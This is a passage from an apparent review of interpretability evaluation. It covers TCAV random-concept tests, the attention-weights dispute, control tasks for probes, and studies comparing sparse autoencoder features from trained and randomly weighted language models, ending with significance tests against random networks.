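Kim (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gave the example of measuring how sensitive a prediction of "zebra" is to the presence of stripes. The user collects pictures of stripes and a set of unrelated pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate them using the activations in one layer. The direction that separates the two sets is the concept vector $v$. For each zebra image $x$ with activations $a(x)$, TCAV calculates how the zebra score $h$ would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

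$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which $S(x)$ is positive.

A layer can have thousands of activations, and with so many dimensions a linear classifier can often separate even two sets of random pictures. The method therefore produces a vector and a score for almost any collection of images. To test whether the score for stripes is meaningful, the user repeats the calculation many times with random pictures in place of the striped ones, then applies a t-test to see whether the two groups of scores differ. A score of 0.8 for stripes is probably meaningful if the random collections all score around 0.5, but not if their scores range from 0.1 to 0.9.

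Kim presented this comparison in 2018 as a guard against spurious concept vectors, so it is an example of researchers checking their own method. It shares a co-author and similar reasoning with the weight randomization test, but TCAV already included it before the full saliency paper came out, so it can't be a result of that paper.

TCAV's comparison keeps the trained network fixed and replaces the concept pictures, such as pictures of stripes, with random ones. This rules out the possibility that random pictures would have done just as well, but it can't show that the network responds to stripes in particular. If most of the striped pictures also show animals on grass, the concept vector may partly represent grass.

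### The dispute over attention weights

Many language models of the 2010s read a text word by word and produced a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention mechanism then gave each word $t$ a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1, and based the prediction on the weighted average:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Attention weights can be displayed as a heat map, and the words with the highest weights treated as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this interpretation in *Attention is not Explanation*. They kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the output.

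Shuffling the attention weights often changed the output very little, even when the network had put most of its weight on a few words. For one negative movie review, in which the word "waste" stood out, the median change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. An important exception was the task of finding diabetes diagnoses in hospital records. When the patient did have diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a great deal, probably because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis.

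Jain and Wallace also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. They often found weights that were almost maximally different. In their view, a heat map that highlights "waste" is misleading if weights that highlight "was" instead produce the same prediction.

Jain and Wallace reversed the weight randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues (2018). Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network and checked whether the explanation changed, whereas Jain and Wallace randomized the explanation and checked whether the network's output changed. Neither their paper nor the reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), *Attention is not not Explanation*, cites the 2018 paper. Some of these researchers may have read it anyway, but there is no documented influence.

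Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that shuffling separates the weights from the part of the network that computes them, though the two were trained together. They also wanted to know whether the networks needed attention in the first place. To find out, they trained new networks with every weight fixed at the same value, and compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1:

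| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb movie reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Stanford movie sentiment | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last three tasks, learned attention made almost no difference. Shuffling the weights could have had little effect there, so Wiegreffe and Pinter thought these tasks provided little evidence about whether attention explains anything. They dropped the two news datasets from their remaining experiments.

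For their other baseline, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random seed and measured how much the attention weights varied. On the Stanford task the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that the very different weights Jain and Wallace had found looked less impressive. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, another 2019 paper, also found very unstable attention on the diabetes data. Comparing seeds serves the same purpose as the ceiling that Valerio and Ticona later used for saliency maps.

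Wiegreffe and Pinter then successfully trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights, though these weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found one text at a time. They tested whether the alternative weights were as useful as the originals by putting them into a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative weights and 0.404 with uniform weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On the anemia task, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals.

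The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction often doesn't depend on one particular set of weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that people looking for a single faithful explanation should be cautious. But the weights aren't arbitrary. Chaszczewicz later used the dispute as an example of how evaluations of explanations come to contradict each other.

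The effect of replacing attention weights also depended on the task and on when the replacement happened. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that replacing the weights did much more damage when a network had to compare two texts or generate one than when it classified a single text. In one comparison, uniform weights lowered performance by 10.4 points if the network had trained with them, but by 29.4 points if the researchers imposed them after training. The smaller figure is better evidence of how much attention contributes, because a network can learn to manage without it.

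These experiments mostly used recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced in most language tasks, but the uniform baseline is still in use. *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) applied it to two networks that interpret recordings of brain activity, fixing the weights during both training and testing. Across three datasets, average performance changed by at most 0.36 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A heat map of the learned weights would therefore be a poor explanation of these networks' performance, even if it looked reasonable.

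### Control tasks for probes

In a typical probing experiment, researchers feed sentences into a language model, record its activations for each word, and train a probe to predict from them whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else. The probe may reach high accuracy just by learning to recognize each word and remember its usual label, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that the model has learned grammar.

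Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "dog" happens to be labeled a preposition, it is a preposition in every sentence. Nothing in English grammar helps with this control task, so the probe has to memorize the labels. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

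$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe labeled 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes would have looked equally good on the real task alone. When they shrank the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on the real task fell only to 97.2%, while selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

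An older baseline is to probe an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman had reported in 2018 that probes on an untrained network could label parts of speech almost as well as probes on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang combined the two controls. Their untrained network kept ELMo's trained representations of individual words but had random weights in the layers that combine words into a context. These are the results for the linear probe:

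| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on an untrained baseline with random weights. But word identity is hardest to read from that layer, which makes memorizing harder, so Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe must be relying on something else the layer had learned. The untrained baseline was clearly worse on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, even without correcting for memorization. A simple probe scored 79.9% on the baseline, compared with 89.7% on ELMo's first layer and 84.5% on its second.

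Control tasks resemble the label randomization test in that both involve training on random labels. But Hewitt and Liang didn't cite Adebayo and colleagues. They discussed Zhang and Bowman's experiments and the 2017 work by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues on networks that memorize random labels, so control tasks arose in parallel. Adebayo and colleagues also retrained the network they wanted to explain, while Hewitt and Liang left the network unchanged and retrained only the probe.

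### Objections to selectivity and recent uses

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need controls but objected to control tasks. It argued that because a word always has the same label in a control task, the best strategy is to memorize the labels. This makes the task very different from learning real grammar, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, so that a probe gets less credit if it needs a lot of effort to reach high accuracy. It argued that this measure needs less tuning of the probe than selectivity.

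*Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompted a language model to do the labeling itself instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That gap made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, because the model's activations identify each word, which is the information the control task requires.

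Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing similar probes on the same task, and a high value doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the model genuinely encodes the property. It also describes the control as random labels for inputs, leaving out the rule that each word keeps the same label wherever it appears. Without that rule, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, so the control couldn't measure memorization.

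Researchers still use control tasks, and some have adapted them to newer questions. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) used the original version for part-of-speech tagging. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on the language models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover a correct answer when transferred. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning.

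To test whether the probes relied on position alone, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. A control probe could still learn that early states usually succeed, but not which of the states at one position do. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one. At the layers the researchers focused on, the real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, so position alone can't explain the result. The control works because the researchers had identified that shortcut beforehand, and it doesn't rule out a shortcut that varies among states at the same position.

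## Trained against random networks: sparse autoencoders and null models, 2023 to 2026

A probe can only test for a property that a researcher has chosen in advance. Around 2023, researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which extract features from a language model's activations without anyone specifying the features beforehand. Many of the features looked meaningful, as the early saliency maps had. Several research groups have since checked whether the results look just as good when the language model or part of the SAE is randomized.

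### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for each one. Individual neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible reason is superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few properties are present at a time.

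An SAE tries to recover those combinations. It is a small network with one wide middle layer, whose units are the features. An encoder calculates how active each feature is for a list of activations $x$, and a decoder uses the active features to rebuild $x$:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, scaled to a length of 1. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features:

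$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Suppose $x$ is (3, 3). Rebuilding it from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) takes two features with activations of 3 each, so the penalty is $6\lambda$. A single feature pointing along the diagonal needs an activation of only 4.24, so the penalty is $4.24\lambda$. If vectors like (3, 3) are common, training will favor the diagonal direction. Some newer SAEs, known as TopK SAEs, have no penalty and keep only the $k$ most active features.

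Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer. The SAE they studied most closely had 4,096 features, including one for DNA sequences and another for Hebrew text.

This procedure can be run on an untrained language model, because an SAE fits a sparse description to whatever activations it receives.

### Scoring features by automatic description

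SAEs often have tens of thousands of features, too many to interpret by hand, so researchers usually have a language model describe and score them. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude passages in which a feature was active to different degrees and had it write a short description of the feature. In a new session, they gave Claude only this description and about 60 new passages, and had it predict how active the feature would be at each token. The feature's score was the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

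Fuzzing, a method that takes less compute, marks tokens in each passage. The marked tokens activate the feature in some passages but not in others, and a language model uses the feature's description to judge which passages are marked correctly.

Both methods favor features that are easy to describe. If a feature is active only on the word "nature", the description "the word *nature*" predicts its activations almost perfectly. But anyone can find that word in a text without looking inside the model, so the high score doesn't show that the SAE has uncovered anything the model learned.

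### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues worried that the features might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. To test this, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled network. Many of its features were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not make much sense of them.

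The automatic score did not reveal the problem. The shuffled model had a higher median score than the trained one because more of its features responded to a single token, which made them trivial to describe. Among the remaining features, those from the trained model scored higher.

Two other measures favored the trained model. One was a blinded human rating, which took into account whether a feature's effect on the model's output made sense. For the other, Claude used a feature's description to predict which tokens the feature would make more likely to come next. The median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's features and 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled model's. The shuffled model's score was almost inevitable, since its output weights were random too. Even so, this comparison tests how the model uses its activations, which was not part of the SAE's training.

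Bricken and colleagues reported the medians in an appendix. Their main text emphasized that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it also shows that they could have reached the opposite one from the automatic score alone.

### Pythia models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with much larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They called it a key sanity check and cited the 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, so the influence of the saliency tests is documented here.

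They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released the weights from before training. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A transformer begins by replacing each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, which it also learns in training. Heap and colleagues therefore randomized the models both with and without their embeddings:

| Version of the model | Embeddings | Other weights |
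|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Fully randomized | Random, with the trained embeddings' mean and variance | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Before training | Original random values | Original random values |
| Noise control | New random numbers each time a token appears | Trained |

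The noise control tested whether the scoring method could give a bad result. Because the same word had a different embedding every time, the text and the activations had no consistent connection for an SAE to find.

For each version, the team trained TopK SAEs on several or all layers, using 100 million tokens of text. They scored 100 randomly chosen features per SAE with the fuzzing method, using Llama 3.1 70B to write the descriptions and make the judgments. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations were often similar too. The 70-million-parameter model was a partial exception, as its randomized versions scored relatively low.

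The results also depended on how the weights were randomized. Models with random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model from before training did. Heap and colleagues suspected this was because training changes the overall size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. Someone who compared the trained model only with the model from before training might therefore mistake a difference in scale for something more interesting.

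### Features that respond to many tokens

Heap and colleagues had expected the trained and random models to have different kinds of features, even where the scores were similar. To check, they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. They used entropy, which Hedström and colleagues had also used to measure the complexity of saliency maps, and calculated it from each token's share of the activity. A feature that is active only on the token "nature" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activity is divided equally among eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$, or about 2.08.

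In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way, so their features were mostly tied to one or a few tokens. This was the clearest difference the team found between trained and random models.

The noise control also had high entropy in every layer, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality. A feature that is active on unrelated tokens has high entropy, and so does one that recognizes many expressions of politeness. Entropy is useful only together with a description score, which was near chance for the noise control. Heap and colleagues presented entropy as a preliminary measure and did not claim that it measures abstractness directly.

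Heap and colleagues wrote that Bricken and colleagues' scores had effectively distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and suggested that trained and random models are easier to tell apart when they are small. This was true of the human ratings and the predictions about next tokens, but the main automatic score was higher for the shuffled model. The two studies therefore agree more than Heap and colleagues recognized. In both, random networks produced features that were easy to describe because they responded to single tokens.

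### Why a random network has describable features

One explanation is that the text already has a sparse structure and a random network preserves it. Suppose that the embedding of a token is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of properties, nearly all of them zero, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The properties now have different directions, the columns of $WD$, but $z$ is the same. An SAE may be able to recover $z$ from the new activations as it could from the old ones. In the simplest case, each property is the identity of a token, and the SAE finds features for single tokens.

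This argument doesn't settle the matter, because real networks also contain nonlinear steps such as ReLU. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with a ReLU and found that the output could be sparser than the input. An SAE could describe the output almost as sparsely when the input was random noise as when it had sparse structure. Random networks may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it. The researchers did not determine which effect is more important in transformers.

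### Chess and Othello

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found a clear difference between trained and random networks. They studied language models trained on chess and Othello transcripts, which list the moves but don't show the board, so a model has to work out where the pieces are. Features from models with random weights scored very poorly on the team's measures.

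These measures did not rely on automatic descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues drew up a set $G$ of facts about the board, such as whether there is a white knight on f3. For each fact $g$, they found the feature $f_i$ and activation threshold $t$ that predicted it best, and averaged the results:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\max_{i,\,t} F_1(f_i, t;\, g)$$

A feature that responds only when a knight moves to f3 has high precision, but it doesn't respond on later turns while the knight stays there, and this low recall reduces its $F_1$ score. To score well, a feature must track information that isn't in the latest move.

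Heap and colleagues attributed the different result to the data. In language, a word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so sparse structure tends to correspond to meaning. Useful concepts in a board game, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. The choice of measure is at least as plausible an explanation. A single-token feature can get an excellent description score but usually doesn't carry enough information to locate all the pieces. Testing the chess models with automatic descriptions as well would help distinguish the two explanations.

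The board game results are also good evidence that SAEs can find things a network has learned. But this kind of test requires knowing the right answers beforehand, which is possible for chess positions but not for most of what a language model represents.

### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomized part of the SAE. This tested whether the scores depend on what the SAE learned, whereas Heap and colleagues had tested whether they depend on what the language model learned, so an SAE could pass one test and fail the other. The title echoes the 2018 saliency paper, but Korznikov and colleagues don't cite it. They do cite Heap and colleagues, so any influence from 2018 is probably indirect.

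The study used three baselines. In the frozen-decoder baseline, each feature has a fixed random direction, and the encoder learns when to activate it. In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder weights are random and fixed, and only the decoder and the activation thresholds are trained. In the soft-frozen-decoder baseline, the directions start out random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

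The main experiments used activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 features. Korznikov and colleagues compared the baselines with fully trained SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction:

- For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge which of 100 passages activated the feature.
- In sparse probing, a simple classifier used a single feature to recognize a concept, such as positive sentiment or a programming language.
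- For causal editing, the researchers swapped feature activations between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan but leaves other facts alone, such as the language spoken there. The score is the average of success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

The best baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 in sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 in causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the baselines matched fully trained SAEs and that the usual tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

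These figures make the baselines look stronger than they are, because they come from different baselines. The results for one common SAE design are more mixed:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

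No baseline matches the fully trained SAE in every column. Only the soft-frozen decoder, the least random of the three, performs comparably in causal editing.

### How random the baselines are

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds like a tight restriction, but it leaves a lot of room in a space with 2,304 dimensions, the number in Gemma 2 2B. Two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Let $r$ be a feature's starting direction and $t$ a meaningful direction at right angles to it. The soft-frozen decoder can move the feature to

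$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

The new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $t$, about 30 times that expected by chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the probability that a given meaningful direction lies within the permitted range of any feature is less than $10^{-315}$. This rules out a close match, but not a partial one that could still be useful.

Their own follow-up experiment partly answers this objection. If a feature must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, it can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a direction at right angles to that start. Under this constraint, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the sparse probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64. The scores therefore don't depend on the features having much freedom to move, although even a similarity of 0.31 is well above chance.

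The frozen decoder is a weak baseline for interpretability because description scores measure when a feature is active, and the encoder determines that. An encoder that learns from a trained language model may find real patterns even if the decoder's directions are random. Freezing the encoder is the more relevant test. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

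The results for causal editing are hard to interpret for another reason. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 for changing the target fact and 1 for leaving other facts intact, so it should average about 0.5. In tests on Llama 3 8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the corresponding fully trained SAE. On that model the test can hardly distinguish a working SAE from a broken one, so a baseline score close to the trained SAE's is weak evidence that the baseline works.

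Korznikov and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three seeds, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two methods perform equally well.

The claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is therefore too strong, but the experiments do show that learning meaningful directions may account for little of a good score. A sparse probing accuracy of 0.72 is well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, but only 0.03 above the 0.69 from an SAE with a frozen decoder. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

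Korznikov and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap between the SAE and the baselines on each measure instead of a single pass-or-fail result. They described their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Artificial data with known features

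Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and built each data point from about 20 of them. Some features appeared in about one data point in 16, others in fewer than one in 100,000. Each SAE had the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

All four SAE designs in the test explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most frequent.

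The two percentages are compatible because some features are active much more often than others. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly every rare feature. This is a weakness because someone might use an SAE specifically to find rare behavior.

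When all the features were equally frequent, the designs differed even more. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them. Another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200, yet it still explained about 67% of the variance. The researchers thought TopK's stricter limit on active features left less room for alternative solutions. But TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma 2 2B, where its frozen baselines were again competitive with the fully trained version.

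The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those of a real language model, and Korznikov and colleagues expected more realistic data to be harder. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again recovered the features best, and the other designs did poorly even though they explained 77% to 89% of the variance.

### A significance test against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analyzed the scans with methods common at the time. The analysis found activity related to emotion. The scan contained so many measurement points that some correlated with the photographs by chance, and the researchers deliberately left out the usual correction for this.

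*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods can find explanations even in neural networks that have learned nothing. It cites the 2018 saliency tests and the sparse autoencoder results of Heap and colleagues as examples. It proposes applying the same method to many random networks and calculating how unusual the trained network's result is by comparison.

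Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the trained network's score on any measure of how good the explanation is, and let $T_b$ be the score of the $b$-th of $B$ random networks. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose that a researcher tests 99 random networks and 4 of them score at least as high as the trained one. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + 4}{99 + 1} = 0.05$$

The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the trained network as a member of the group. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it would have a 5% chance of finishing in the top five.

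With $B$ random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are enough to get below 0.05, but only if none of them matches the trained network's score. Running 20 takes little compute for a linear probe but a lot for an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE. At that rate, 20 random networks would take 10 days and 99 would take about 50.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each. The first task was to classify movie reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained model were much more accurate than guessing, but not significantly more accurate than probes on random versions of BERT. The second task was to label parts of speech, and only probes on the middle layers were significantly more accurate than those on the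 random networks. Layers without a significant advantage can still contain relevant information, because much of it is already available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which already explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's later layers did slightly better than the embeddings, which put them about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. A result can therefore be highly statistically significant even when most of what the probe finds was already in the embeddings, so the size of the difference needs to be reported alongside the p-value.

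The result also depends on which random networks the researcher chooses. If the embeddings had been random too, the test would have measured the effect of training the whole model rather than just its layers. Other options include randomizing a single block, randomly rotating the activations or using a partly trained copy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the choice, since each option tests a different hypothesis about where the result comes from.

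### When several explanations fit

A low p-value still doesn't show that an explanation is the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network with an input $X$ that is either 0 or 1. Two units, $A$ and $B$, both copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off one unit, the output is still correct, so whichever unit is left on seems to explain the network by itself.

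Both explanations fit this network perfectly, so comparing it with random networks can't settle which is correct, but further experiments can. If the researcher sets $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the output changes to 1, which contradicts the explanation based only on $B$. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation based only on $A$ in the same way. In a large language model, though, researchers usually don't know in advance which units perform the same function.

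### Defenses of sparse autoencoders

One reply to the random-network results is that a random network also computes something. Heap and colleagues themselves noted that an SAE might faithfully describe how a random network preserves the structure of its input. Yona and Greenfeld had made a similar point about saliency maps. On this view, the SAE hasn't failed, but it is a mistake to assume that the network learned every feature that has a good description.

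Another reply is that the scoring method is at fault. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, an interpretability researcher who blogs as agarriga argued that Heap and colleagues' results were more likely to mean that automatic interpretation is still poor than that SAEs don't work. The entropy results support this, since the features differed in a way the description scores missed. So do the board game results, where a different measure separated trained from random networks.

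Heap and colleagues came to take much the same position. Their paper was first titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but the version presented as a poster at ICLR 2026 is called *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new title places the problem in the metrics. They stated that they were not claiming SAEs learn nothing more from a trained model than from a random one.

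This defense also weakens the case for SAEs. Much of the evidence in their favor came from the same kind of description score, which can't show that an SAE has succeeded if it can't show that one has failed. Supporters then need other evidence, such as experiments in which changing a feature changes the model's output as predicted. Bricken and colleagues had done this by fixing a feature at a high value and checking that the text the model generated matched the feature's description.

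Interest in SAEs declined, but comparisons with random networks were only one of several reasons. According to agarriga, the turning point seemed to come when Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was disappointed with SAEs and would work on probes instead. The announcement's title refers to negative results on practical tasks, not to random baselines. The same blog post also mentions poor reconstruction and theoretical doubts about whether a model's concepts are directions at all.

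### Baselines for newer tools

Automatic description scores were still in use in late 2026. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a language model in which only a few neurons are active at a time, so that researchers can interpret them without an SAE. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of these neurons and used the descriptions to classify new passages, with an average accuracy of 0.866, where guessing would give 0.5. A dense model of the same width scored 0.667, and a dense model that predicted text as well as the sparse one scored 0.605.

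The comparison with dense models of the same width controls for size and suggests that sparsity makes the neurons easier to describe. But an untrained sparse model might also score well if its neurons responded to single tokens, as many features from random networks do. Comparisons with guessing and with a trained dense model therefore can't show how much of the 0.866 comes from training.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in models where most weights are zero. It counts a weight as interpretable only if its description holds up reliably on ten separate sets of new text. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed, compared with about 1% in a dense model and almost none in a second dense model that served as a control. For each weight, the study also marks the range of scores expected if the weight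 were not interpretable, a null model that guards against descriptions that succeed by luck. Running the same analysis on a sparse network with random weights would show whether the interpretable weights result from training or from sparsity alone.
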